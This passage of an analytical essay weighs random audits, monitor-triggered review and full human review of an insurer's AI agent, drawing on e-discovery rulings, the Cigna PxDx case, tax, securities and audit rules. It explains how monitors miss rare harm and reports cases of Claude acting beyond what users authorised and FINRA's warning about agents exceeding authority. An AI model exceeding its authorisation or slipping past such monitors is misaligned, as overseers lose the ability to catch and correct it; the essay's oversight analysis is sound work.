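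Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training, and a small coding model gave up to 52% fewer false answers than with the best alternative methods they tried. So penalties can improve an AI system if someone uses the audit results to train it. The insurer probably buys its agent from a developer and cannot retrain it. Even if it could, a 1% sample would supply two or three examples of harmful actions a year, which is very little to learn from.

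Many of the insurer's harmful actions are also plain mistakes. The agent that misread the surgeon's letter had nothing to gain, so no penalty would have deterred it, but better software or a second check of the letter might have prevented the mistake.

Audits may still deter the people around the agent. Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits to make research staff study AI-written work more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions put more effort into checking automated advice. At the insurer, the manager who decides how much the agent may do alone would have a good reason to restrict it beforehand if they had to explain every harmful action found in the sample.

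## Does reviewing only the suspicious actions do better?

The insurer's staff can find far more harmful actions by reviewing actions that a monitor flags as suspicious than by reviewing a random sample of the same size. But reviewing only flagged actions is much less useful for estimating how many harmful actions remain, because the staff never see the ones the monitor misses.

### How the score decides what people read

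The monitor gives each action a score, and people read every action that scores above a cutoff. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that score above the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. A lower cutoff raises both rates, so the insurer catches more harmful actions but has more actions to read.

Suppose the insurer's monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 19 of the month's 20 harmful actions, missing one, and also flags about 10,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. That is roughly as many actions as the staff can read in a month.

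Only about 1 in 530 flagged actions is harmful, even though the monitor is accurate, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 50,000 to 1. The 1% of harmless actions flagged by mistake therefore far outnumber the 95% of harmful actions caught. Raising the hit rate to 100% would catch just one more harmful action. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help the staff more, because they would have only about 1,000 actions to read and 1 in 54 would be harmful.

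A random sample of 10,000 actions contains 0.2 harmful ones on average, so the monitor shows staff 95 times as many for the same amount of reading. To come across 19 by random sampling, they would have to read about 950,000 actions. Even a mediocre monitor would be worth having, because with a hit rate of 30% and the same false alarm rate, it would still flag six harmful actions a month.

### What the flagged actions leave unknown

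The insurer's 95% figure comes only from tests, in which someone gives the monitor examples of harmful actions and counts how many it flags. If it flags 95 out of 100, its true hit rate is very likely at least 90%, but only for harm that resembles the examples. A test built from fraud and data leaks doesn't measure how often the monitor will flag a refusal based on a misreading of a surgeon's letter.

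Reading only the flagged actions does not show how many harmful actions the monitor missed. If staff find 19 harmful actions among the flagged actions, the monitor may have caught 19 out of 20 or 19 out of 1,000. The last column of the table shows how likely staff are to discover the difference by also reading 3,000 random actions from the roughly 990,000 unflagged ones.

| Harmful actions in the month | Flagged | Missed | Hit rate | Chance that 3,000 unflagged actions include a missed one |
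|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 38 | 19 | 19 | 50% | 6% |
| 190 | 19 | 171 | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 981 | 2% | 95% |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no analysis of the flagged items alone can solve this problem. If every unflagged item were harmful, an auditor who reads only flagged items would still see the same evidence, so any limit the auditor puts on the missed harm must allow for this possibility. Without further assumptions, the only safe limit is the total number of unflagged items.

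### Sampling the unflagged actions

The remedy is to read a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag. If 3,000 such actions are all harmless, the rule of three gives, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of 0.1% on the harmful share, or about 990 of the 990,000 unflagged actions. Staff found 19 harmful actions among those flagged, so the insurer can conclude only that the monitor caught at least about 2% of the harmful actions. The monitor may well be much better than that, but the insurer's only evidence for this is the original tests.

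For a tighter bound, the insurer's staff would have to read far more. They would have to find no harm in about 29,000 unflagged actions to rule out 100 or more missed actions, and in about 138,000 to rule out 20 or more. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that choosing the actions more cleverly can't reduce this work by much. Their formula covers any method that keeps the risk of error at 5%, wherever the missed actions lie, and succeeds 95% of the time when there are none. With any such method, staff would have to read at least about 45,000 unflagged actions on average to rule out 20 or more missed actions, which is more than four times what they can read in a month.

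The monitor is a good way for the insurer to find harm, but it hardly helps prove that there was none. Auditors who sample only the unflagged actions avoid checking flagged ones, but those make up just 1% of the log, so the saving is about 1%.

The method is much more informative when what reviewers are looking for is common. In an example from *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits*, a program selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Auditors find 100 relevant sentences in a random 500 of the selected ones and none in a random 300 of the rest. This gives them 95% confidence that the program found at least 85% of the relevant sentences. Because the selected sentences include thousands of relevant ones, missing up to 853 others makes only a modest difference. The insurer has found 19 harmful actions and could have missed up to 990 more, which would be nearly all of them.

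Reviewing flagged actions already fills the staff's month, so 3,000 extra checks would mean hiring people or raising the cutoff for flagging and missing more harm. In the split described earlier, staff read the 9,000 highest-scoring actions and a random 1,000 of the others. Even if they found no harm in the random sample, they could still have missed almost 3,000 harmful actions.

If the sample turns up an action the monitor missed, the insurer will want to adjust the monitor to catch similar ones. It then needs a fresh sample to assess the adjusted monitor. The old sample would make the monitor look better than it is, since the insurer tuned it to those cases.

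### Software that selects documents for lawsuits

Lawyers have dealt with the same problem for more than a decade. In American and English civil cases, each side must search its own files and hand over the relevant documents, a process Americans call discovery and the English call disclosure. A large company may have millions of emails, so lawyers use software to select which ones people read or which ones to hand over.

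*Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), the first English judgment to approve this kind of software, describes the process. A senior lawyer marks a sample of documents (1,600 to 1,800 in this case) as relevant or irrelevant. The software learns from these examples and sorts the rest. Lawyers then review random samples of the sorted documents without seeing how the software classified them, correct its mistakes, and repeat the process until it makes few enough.

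The case involved about 3.1 million files. Reading them all would have cost at least several million pounds, while estimates for the software were about £180,000 to £470,000 plus monthly hosting. English procedure requires only a "reasonable search", and Matthews considered a full manual review unreasonable where a cheaper automated method existed. Both sides had also agreed to the software.

An American court first approved this kind of review software in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination case with more than three million emails. The employees who had sued objected that nobody could tell whether the software was accurate. A district judge upheld the approval, saying that there is "no review tool that guarantees perfection" and that people reading by hand make mistakes too. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, the magistrate judge who had given the original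 approval called it settled law that courts will let a party use such software if it wants to, and said that they should not hold software to a higher standard than manual review (Peck, 2015).

But the courts have required checks on the software. The procedure that Peck approved required each side to sample the documents its software had classified as irrelevant, hand over any relevant ones it found, and tell the other side the results.

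A lawsuit over drug prices shows why the documents a search leaves out need checking too. The manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, planned to search by keyword and offered to discuss further searches only if its opponents reasonably believed that something was missing. The opponents wanted a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the sample because it would show how many documents the search had missed. Mallinckrodt had complained about the expense but provided no evidence of it. The court stressed that disclosure must be reasonable but need not be perfect.

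It set the sample at 95% confidence with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, or about 2,400 documents out of a million. That is enough to detect a search that misses a substantial share of the relevant material. If the insurer applied the same standard and found no harm in its sample, it could still have missed about 1,240 harmful actions in the month.

English courts have intervened when one side did not share its review method with the other. In *Triumph Controls v Primus* (2018), a dispute over the sale of an aerospace manufacturing business, keyword searches produced some 450,000 documents. According to the trade magazine Building, Triumph reviewed about 230,000 of them and sampled 1% of the rest. The sample suggested that only about 840 of the remaining 220,000 documents (0.38%) were relevant, so Triumph stopped. Mondaq's *Judge criticises unilateral decisions taken by a party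 during the disclosure process* reports that the judge found neither the software review nor the sampling transparent or independently verifiable. Triumph had chosen the software unilaterally, and it was not apparent that a senior lawyer had overseen it. The judge ordered a manual search of a quarter of the unread documents, about 55,000.

These rulings are a precedent for triggered review. Courts have let software choose which documents people read when both sides could examine the method and someone sampled the documents it excluded. An insurer that publishes neither its monitor's test results nor its samples resembles Triumph more than the parties in *Pyrrho*.

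The precedent is weaker for decisions about people. A litigant owes its opponent a reasonable search for documents, and it can meet that duty even if it misses some. But under rules such as Article 22 of the GDPR, the insurer has a duty to each claimant, and a reasonable search for wrongful refusals does not meet its duty to a claimant whose wrongful refusal it missed.

### Unequal chances of selection

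Auditors can focus on suspicious actions and still sample at random. They can give high-scoring actions a higher chance of selection, then correct for the unequal chances with the weighting described earlier, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

Suppose the insurer divides its 1,000,000 actions into three groups by score and reads 10,000 in all:

| Score | Actions | Staff read | Each find counts as | Harmful actions (unknown to staff) |
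|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | All 5,000 | 1 | 16 |
| Middle | 45,000 | 3,000, or 1 in 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Low | 950,000 | 2,000, or 1 in 475 | 475 | 1 |

Staff find all 16 in the top group. Each of the three in the middle group has a 1 in 15 chance of selection and counts as 15 if staff find it, so it adds 1 to the estimate on average. The one in the low group also adds 1 on average. The average estimate is therefore 16 + 3 + 1 = 20, the true number, even though staff read the groups at very different rates. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

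The estimate can still be wrong in any single month. In about four months out of five, staff find only the 16 and estimate 16. If they also find one of the middle three, the estimate is 31. Once in 475 months on average, they find the one in the low group, which adds 475 to the estimate. The typical error (standard deviation) is about 23 actions, compared with about 44 for a uniform sample of the same size.

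This advantage depends on the quality of the scores. If 10 of the 20 harmful actions had low scores and the others had high ones, the estimate would still be right on average, but its typical error would rise to about 69, worse than for the uniform sample. The upper bound is also weaker, because even if the 2,000 checks in the low group found no harmful actions, that group could still contain up to about 1,400.

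American courts have used this method in disclosure. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) required each party that used selection software to draw 500 documents from those it had identified as relevant, 500 from those its reviewers had rejected and 2,000 from those the software had excluded. The party then scales each group's result up to the group's full size. If the software had excluded 800,000 documents, for example, each relevant one in the sample of 2,000 would count as 400.

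A lawyer who knows the case reviews all 3,000 documents in a single mixed set, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had classified it. The insurer could easily do the same. Staff who know that the monitor did not flag an action may review it less carefully, which would make the unflagged actions look safer than they are.

The order treats an estimated hit rate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are important and new, or marginal and duplicative. At that hit rate, the insurer would miss four to six harmful actions a month. These can't be discounted as duplicates, as missed emails sometimes can, because each wrongly refused claimant is harmed separately.

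### What the affected person gets

Triggered review does not help a claimant whose wrongful refusal scores below the cutoff. If the refusal scores above it, a reviewer may notice the mistake and correct it, but the claimant could not have demanded the review, had no chance to send evidence, and may never learn that it happened. The score depends on what the insurer wants to find, and the claimant has no say in it.

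This changes if a complaint also triggers a review. The claimant then chooses which case is reviewed, as the right to human intervention requires. The complaint must guarantee a review whatever the monitor's score, because if it only raised the score, the file could still fall below the cutoff in a busy month. Reviewing the files of the 100 claimants who ask each month would leave staff time to review about 6,000 other actions.

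Complaints can't replace the monitor or the random sample either, because some customers, such as the one whose medical report went to the wrong address, may not know that anything has happened.

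## Does having a person review every decision work better?

A person who reads every decision will usually catch more harmful ones than someone who reads a random 1%, but far fewer than you might expect from "human review". Reviewers who see thousands of similar cases stop examining them closely. In one large experiment, reviewers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

### The signatures at Cigna

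The best-known example comes from American health insurance. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. According to internal documents, doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

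Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the two don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the refusal. Former employees told reporters that the doctors saw no patient records and signed in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took 10 seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

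Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which lawyers for both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna says that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal, and that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. It also says that PxDx speeds up payment of claims with the right codes. In a statement quoted by Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna added that patients do not lose care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most pay nothing extra.

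Part of this defence is plausible. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may need very little time to confirm that a claim lists a different one. But then the software has effectively made the decision, and the doctor's signature adds almost nothing.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in July 2023. Their insurance plans stated that a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because doctors operated the software. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

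The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. At this stage a court assumes that the allegations are true, so it has not yet determined how Cigna's doctors worked. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that both sides signed in August. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

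### Approval prompts for AI agents

Cigna had a financial reason to keep its reviews short. Users of AI agents also approve nearly everything, even though they have a reason to be careful because the agent is working on their own files.

Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Their 39% rejection rate for plans Claude presented for approval is more revealing. Users have more to disagree with in a plan than in repeated requests to run routine commands.

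Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

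An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

These results fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, though boredom would produce much the same pattern. The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial interest in running it with fewer interruptions. Still, these weaknesses don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

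Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where the classifier approves actions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have done different work.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks actions that could do real damage, and Claude usually tries a safer approach when one is blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has therefore replaced review of every action with automated monitoring and review triggered by repeated blocks.

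Anthropic still recommends that people check risky changes to working systems themselves. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and Anthropic wrote that the classifier could not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists have studied a related problem for two decades. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually spend less time looking.

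Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but letting people correct their answers removed most of the effect. Ten people searched for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 31% when 2% did. Another ten people did the same task but could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed 4% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered too fast. The remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, but a study with ten people in the group could easily have missed a real difference.

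Specialists who take their time can also miss many cases when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers under normal clinical conditions, but only 12% of the same cancers when they read them in a set where cancer was common.

Mitroff later found a much stronger effect with rarer targets. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

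Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, mainly blames lapses of attention. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people demand more proof before reporting a rare target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stays about the same. It also cites recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned how accurate their answers were. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. Feedback can't be the only cause, because Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving any.

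Reading an insurance claim is different from searching a picture, so none of these percentages carries over directly. But harmful actions at the insurer, at one in 50,000, are at least 50 times rarer than most of what these experiments tested. A full-time reviewer who spent two minutes on each action would work for about ten months, on average, between harmful actions.

### What full review would cost the insurer

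Reading all 1,000,000 of the agent's monthly actions at the same two minutes each would take about 33,300 hours. At 160 working hours per person, the insurer would need 208 full-time reviewers. It now has about two, who can read 10,000 actions a month. If an hour of review costs 40 euros, full review would cost about 1.3 million euros a month, compared with about 13,000 euros for the current staff.

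The table compares the results for the month's 20 harmful actions. It again assumes a monitor that flags 19 of them among roughly 10,000 actions.

| What staff read | Reviewers | Caught at 90% sensitivity | Caught at 50% sensitivity | Cost per harmful action caught, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 actions | 208 | 18 | 10 | €74,000 |
| 10,000 flagged actions | 2 | 17 | 9.5 | €780 |
| 10,000 random actions | 2 | 0.18 | 0.1 | €74,000 |

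Full review catches about a hundred times as many harmful actions as the random sample, even if reviewers miss half of the harmful actions they read. It also costs proportionally more, so it finds no more harm per euro. Reading only the actions flagged by the monitor catches nearly as many harmful actions as full review and takes two people instead of 208, provided that the monitor works as well on real harm as it did in tests.

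Reviewer sensitivity matters more than it may seem from the table. If the insurer's reviewers missed harmful actions as often as Anthropic's testers did, full review would cost 1.3 million euros and catch only about three of the 20 harmful actions.

If an insurer had to review every action but could not afford 208 reviewers, it might ask its two reviewers to cover the whole log. They would have 1.2 seconds per action, the same as the reported average at Cigna.

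Glancing at every action could catch more harmful ones than carefully checking a sample. If reviewers check 1% of actions and detect 90% of the harmful ones in that sample, they catch about 0.9% of all harmful actions, so a glance at every action needs to catch only 0.9% to match them. Reviewers might manage that when the harm is obvious, such as a payment with three extra zeros. But they would not notice that the agent had misread a surgeon's letter, because they would have no time to open it.

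The careful sample is much better for estimating how much harm the agent does. If reviewers find no harmful actions in it, the insurer can set an upper bound of about 330 harmful actions a month, allowing for the 10% that these reviewers miss. If the hurried reviewers find nothing, the insurer learns very little unless it knows how often they miss harmful actions. It could still truthfully report that people had checked every action and found no problems.

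### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. Reviewers often defer to the software when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

Green argues that such policies can themselves do harm. Requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed or controversial system, because the oversight appears to provide protection. It also lets the agency and the software's developer shift blame to the employee who signed off on the decision. Green would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Green also wants the public to be able to scrutinise the justification and the evidence.

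The reports about Cigna fit this argument well. Each refusal carried a doctor's signature, so the paperwork suggested that a doctor had considered every case.

Green's argument supports sampling less than it may appear to. A clean audit can legitimise a bad system as easily as a reviewer's signature can, especially if the public doesn't know that an audit could come back clean even with 300 harmful actions a month. His standard also applies to any form of oversight, so an insurer that replaced its reviewers with sampling would have to show that sampling works.

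### How to make review real

Defenders of human review can reply that Cigna's doctors and Anthropic's testers worked in conditions that almost guaranteed failure, and an employer can change those conditions.

Reviewers need enough time, since nobody can assess a medical case in 1.2 seconds, but more time does not help much by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in order to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that raised detection was inserting short periods in which targets were common and telling people whether their answers were right, though this also caused more false alarms.

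An insurer that plants known wrongful refusals to measure how often its reviewers catch them could also tell the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Anthropic's experiment was essentially this kind of test, with one planted command per person.

Reviewers also need information that the software did not use or may have misread. Someone who sees only the agent's summary of a surgeon's letter can't tell if the summary is wrong. Van Terheyden's outside reviewer reached the right answer after reading his medical record, while the doctors who signed PxDx refusals reportedly saw no records.

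Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the software, because they will seldom do so if they expect to get in trouble. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. An employer that wants independent judgment could instead track how often reviewers change the outcome. An override rate close to zero may mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading the cases. The employer can find out which by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

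People correct mistakes when conditions allow it. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, 94% of the corrections fixed a missed target, though nobody had told participants that they had missed it. Claude Code users also reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people use their judgment when a request calls for it.

All this works best when reviewers have fewer cases and a larger share of them are harmful. Suppose the insurer has people review only the 2,000 monthly refusals, of which 12 (0.6%) are wrongful. That share is similar to the share of cancers in breast screening. If reviewers also missed 30%, they would catch about eight of the 12. Following all 2,000 claims from start to finish would take about 17 full-time staff, which is expensive but possible. The reply to Green is therefore convincing for a limited set of serious decisions, but much less so for a million actions.

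### Error rates and legal duties

Supporters of sampling can often fairly complain that critics compare its known gaps with an imaginary reviewer who reads everything and misses nothing. If full review catches 14% of harmful actions in practice, an insurer could do far better with a good monitor, a random sample of the actions the monitor does not flag, and a few careful reviewers.

But companies still have a duty to review each decision, even if they perform it badly. The California court held that a plan that promises a medical director's decision requires one, even though Cigna's medical directors had allegedly done so little. A signature on an unread file would not satisfy SB 1120 or the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement either. A company that signs every refusal unread breaks such a rule in all cases, and if it switches to properly reviewing a random 1%, it still breaks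 the rule in the other 99%.

Evidence that reviewers perform badly is therefore mainly a reason to change the law or enforce it better. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. He also argued that everyone benefits when health care costs less. Legislators could accept that argument, as Congress did when it exempted automatically calculated tax penalties from a supervisor's approval, but an insurer can't exempt itself by auditing a sample.

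## Where do regulators already accept checks on a sample?

Regulators accept checks on a sample in tax assessment, securities trading and financial auditing, but each field also has some other step that applies to every case. Government lawyers had been checking only a small portion of the FBI's searches of Americans' communications, but in 2024 Congress required an audit of every search.

### Tax assessments in Germany

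A German tax office can assess a person's income tax without any official seeing the return. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the general law on tax procedure, has allowed this since 2017 if nothing about the case calls for an official. Software still checks every return for signs that the state could lose tax, according to *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit court (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz). If the software finds one, it sends a note to an official.

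Section 88(5) sets minimum conditions for this software. It must randomly select enough cases for officials to check comprehensively, though the Code doesn't specify how many are enough. Officials must also examine every case the software flags, and they can select further cases themselves. The tax authorities must regularly review whether the software achieves its aims. They must not publish details of how it works if this could endanger consistent and lawful taxation, since people who knew what triggers a flag could avoid it.

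In most cases they receive, officials are supposed to deal only with the software's notes, such as one about a figure that differs sharply from last year's. But the same audit court explained in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that officials may not limit their check of randomly selected cases to the notes. Otherwise the sample could not reveal what the software misses.

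Bavaria's audit court, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, found deficits in how officials processed the randomly selected cases. In June 2023 a committee of the Bavarian parliament asked the government to report on improvements, and in November 2024 the finance ministry replied that it had taken concrete measures, according to the court's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer*. So a legal duty to sample does not guarantee that officials will check the sample carefully, and in Bavaria an outside auditor had to raise the problem.

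Checking a sample of returns mostly protects the state. If the software accepts a return that claims too many deductions, the treasury loses money and the taxpayer has no reason to complain. A taxpayer who pays too much because of a mistake needs a different remedy. Under the Fiscal Code, anyone can object to an assessment within a month, free of charge, and the tax office must then examine the whole case again. A taxpayer who is still dissatisfied can go to court.

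Taxpayers can also get an official involved before the assessment by using a field on the return for information they think the software can't handle properly. An entry there counts as a reason for an official to process that part of the case. Before departing substantially from the return to the taxpayer's disadvantage, the office should normally hear the taxpayer.

The right to object works well here because taxpayers know their own income and receive a notice with the figures. Someone who declared 3,000 euros in travel costs and sees 300 in the notice can spot the error without knowing anything about the software. The insurer's claimants would find it harder to spot an error if the agent refused a claim after misreading a surgeon's letter they had never seen.

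### Securities firms

The supervision rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government oversight, appears to require review of every decision. Under Rule 3110, a firm must have procedures for a registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise, to review all transactions in its securities business and document the review in writing.

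A supplementary provision lets the firm use a risk-based review system. The principal need not review each transaction in detail if the system gives the firm enough information to focus on the areas with the most numerous and most serious risks of violations. For example, a program might screen 200,000 trades a day and send 300 unusual ones to a principal. FINRA introduced the current version of the provision in *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014).

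Checking a sample is legally acceptable here because the duty concerns the quality of the supervisory system. FINRA's *Supervision*, a summary of the rules, explains that the system must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. A firm with such a system can therefore miss a bad trade without breaking Rule 3110. The customer who lost money may still have a claim against the firm over the trade itself.

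The rules on letters, emails and messages follow the same pattern. According to FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, the text of the rule, firms must identify messages on subjects that require review, and a registered principal must carry out and record the review. For other messages, the firm decides how much to read based on risk. FINRA's 2007 guidance accepts random samples as one method and sets no minimum percentage, but the amount must be reasonable for the firm's size and business. A firm that doesn't review all correspondence before it goes out must also have procedures for staff training, documentation of that training, and follow-up surveillance. According to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 3110.06*, a summary by a company that sells archiving software, this surveillance would probably require the firm to capture all the correspondence.

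Firms must still take some steps in every case. They must keep business communications for at least three years, including those nobody reviews, and they must capture, acknowledge and respond to every written customer complaint. A principal must also approve each recommended purchase of a deferred variable annuity, a retirement product that is often expensive to leave early, before the firm sends the application to the insurer. A principal must generally approve advertising and other written material for more than 25 retail investors before the firm uses it, because a mistake in it reaches many people at once.

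That last rule could matter a lot for AI agents. If an agent writes a separate answer to each of 1,000 customers, the answers are correspondence, which the firm can review based on risk. If the agent sends all of them the same market commentary, a principal may have to approve the text first, even though the number of actions is the same.

FINRA addressed AI agents in its 2026 regulatory oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and decisions, and how to restrict what agents can do. The report added no new legal requirements and set no audit rate. An agent can't register with FINRA, but its trades are still the firm's transactions,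 so the existing rule covers them.

### Financial audits

Financial auditors openly rely on samples. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large or important enough to influence a reasonable investor. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for this, which the standards describe as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor must reduce audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong, to an appropriately low level, but cannot eliminate it.

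Materiality makes sampling practical. Suppose the insurer's auditors decide that an error of 1 million euros would be material. If the agent wrongly refused 400 valid claims worth 2,000 euros each, the error would total 800,000 euros, and the auditors could correctly approve the accounts even though 400 people had not been paid.

Auditors also use samples to test a company's controls, such as a rule that a second employee must approve large payments. If the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%, 59 tests with no failures are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the control meets that limit. This method is sensible for testing a routine that either works or doesn't, but not for finding harm as rare as the insurer's.

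Bookkeeping covers every transaction. American law requires listed companies to keep records that accurately reflect their transactions in reasonable detail, so an auditor can trace any item back to an invoice or a bank statement. The auditor must be independent of the company, although the company pays for the audit. If a material error emerges later, the company can correct and republish its accounts, but investors who sold their shares in the meantime may have lost money.

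Software can now test every transaction for some purposes. A program can compare all of a company's sales invoices with its orders and delivery records in a few minutes, where an auditor would once have pulled 50 from a file. This removes the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but the program can still miss problems. For example, if an employee invents a matching order, delivery record and invoice, the program will pass all three.

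The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, changed its standards in 2024 to deal with such programs, but it did not make full testing compulsory. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to select items for investigation must consider whether those items are misstatements, indicate weak controls, or reveal a risk missing from the original plan. The auditor must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information the company received from outside sources.

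This treatment is more cautious than the phrase "100% testing" suggests. If software checks 500,000 invoices and flags 4,000, the auditor can't just report that every invoice was tested, because the evidence depends on what people do about the 4,000. The same applies to the insurer if it runs a monitor over a million actions and calls them all reviewed.

### The NSA's sample

In a rare case, an American court used a random sample to estimate how often a government surveillance program broke the rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, had to approve the government's procedures every year.

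In May 2011 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting more electronic communications than the court knew. The NSA took some data directly from internet traffic, capturing whole "transactions" that could contain many separate messages. Only one of those messages had to involve a target, and the rest could be between Americans who had nothing to do with the investigation. In its *Memorandum Opinion* that October, the court noted that this was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major program in less than three years.

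The NSA had collected more than 13.25 million such transactions in six months, and the court accepted that a meaningful review of them all was "not feasible". NSA staff instead examined a random sample of 50,440. Of these, 5,081 contained several messages, and 10 of those 5,081 included at least one message sent entirely within the United States, which the program was not supposed to collect.

Simple extrapolation gives about 2,600 such transactions in the six months. The NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965, and the court estimated roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year. The sample was useful because there were thousands of violations. With only 20 in the whole collection, a sample of this size would have had about a 7% chance of including any.

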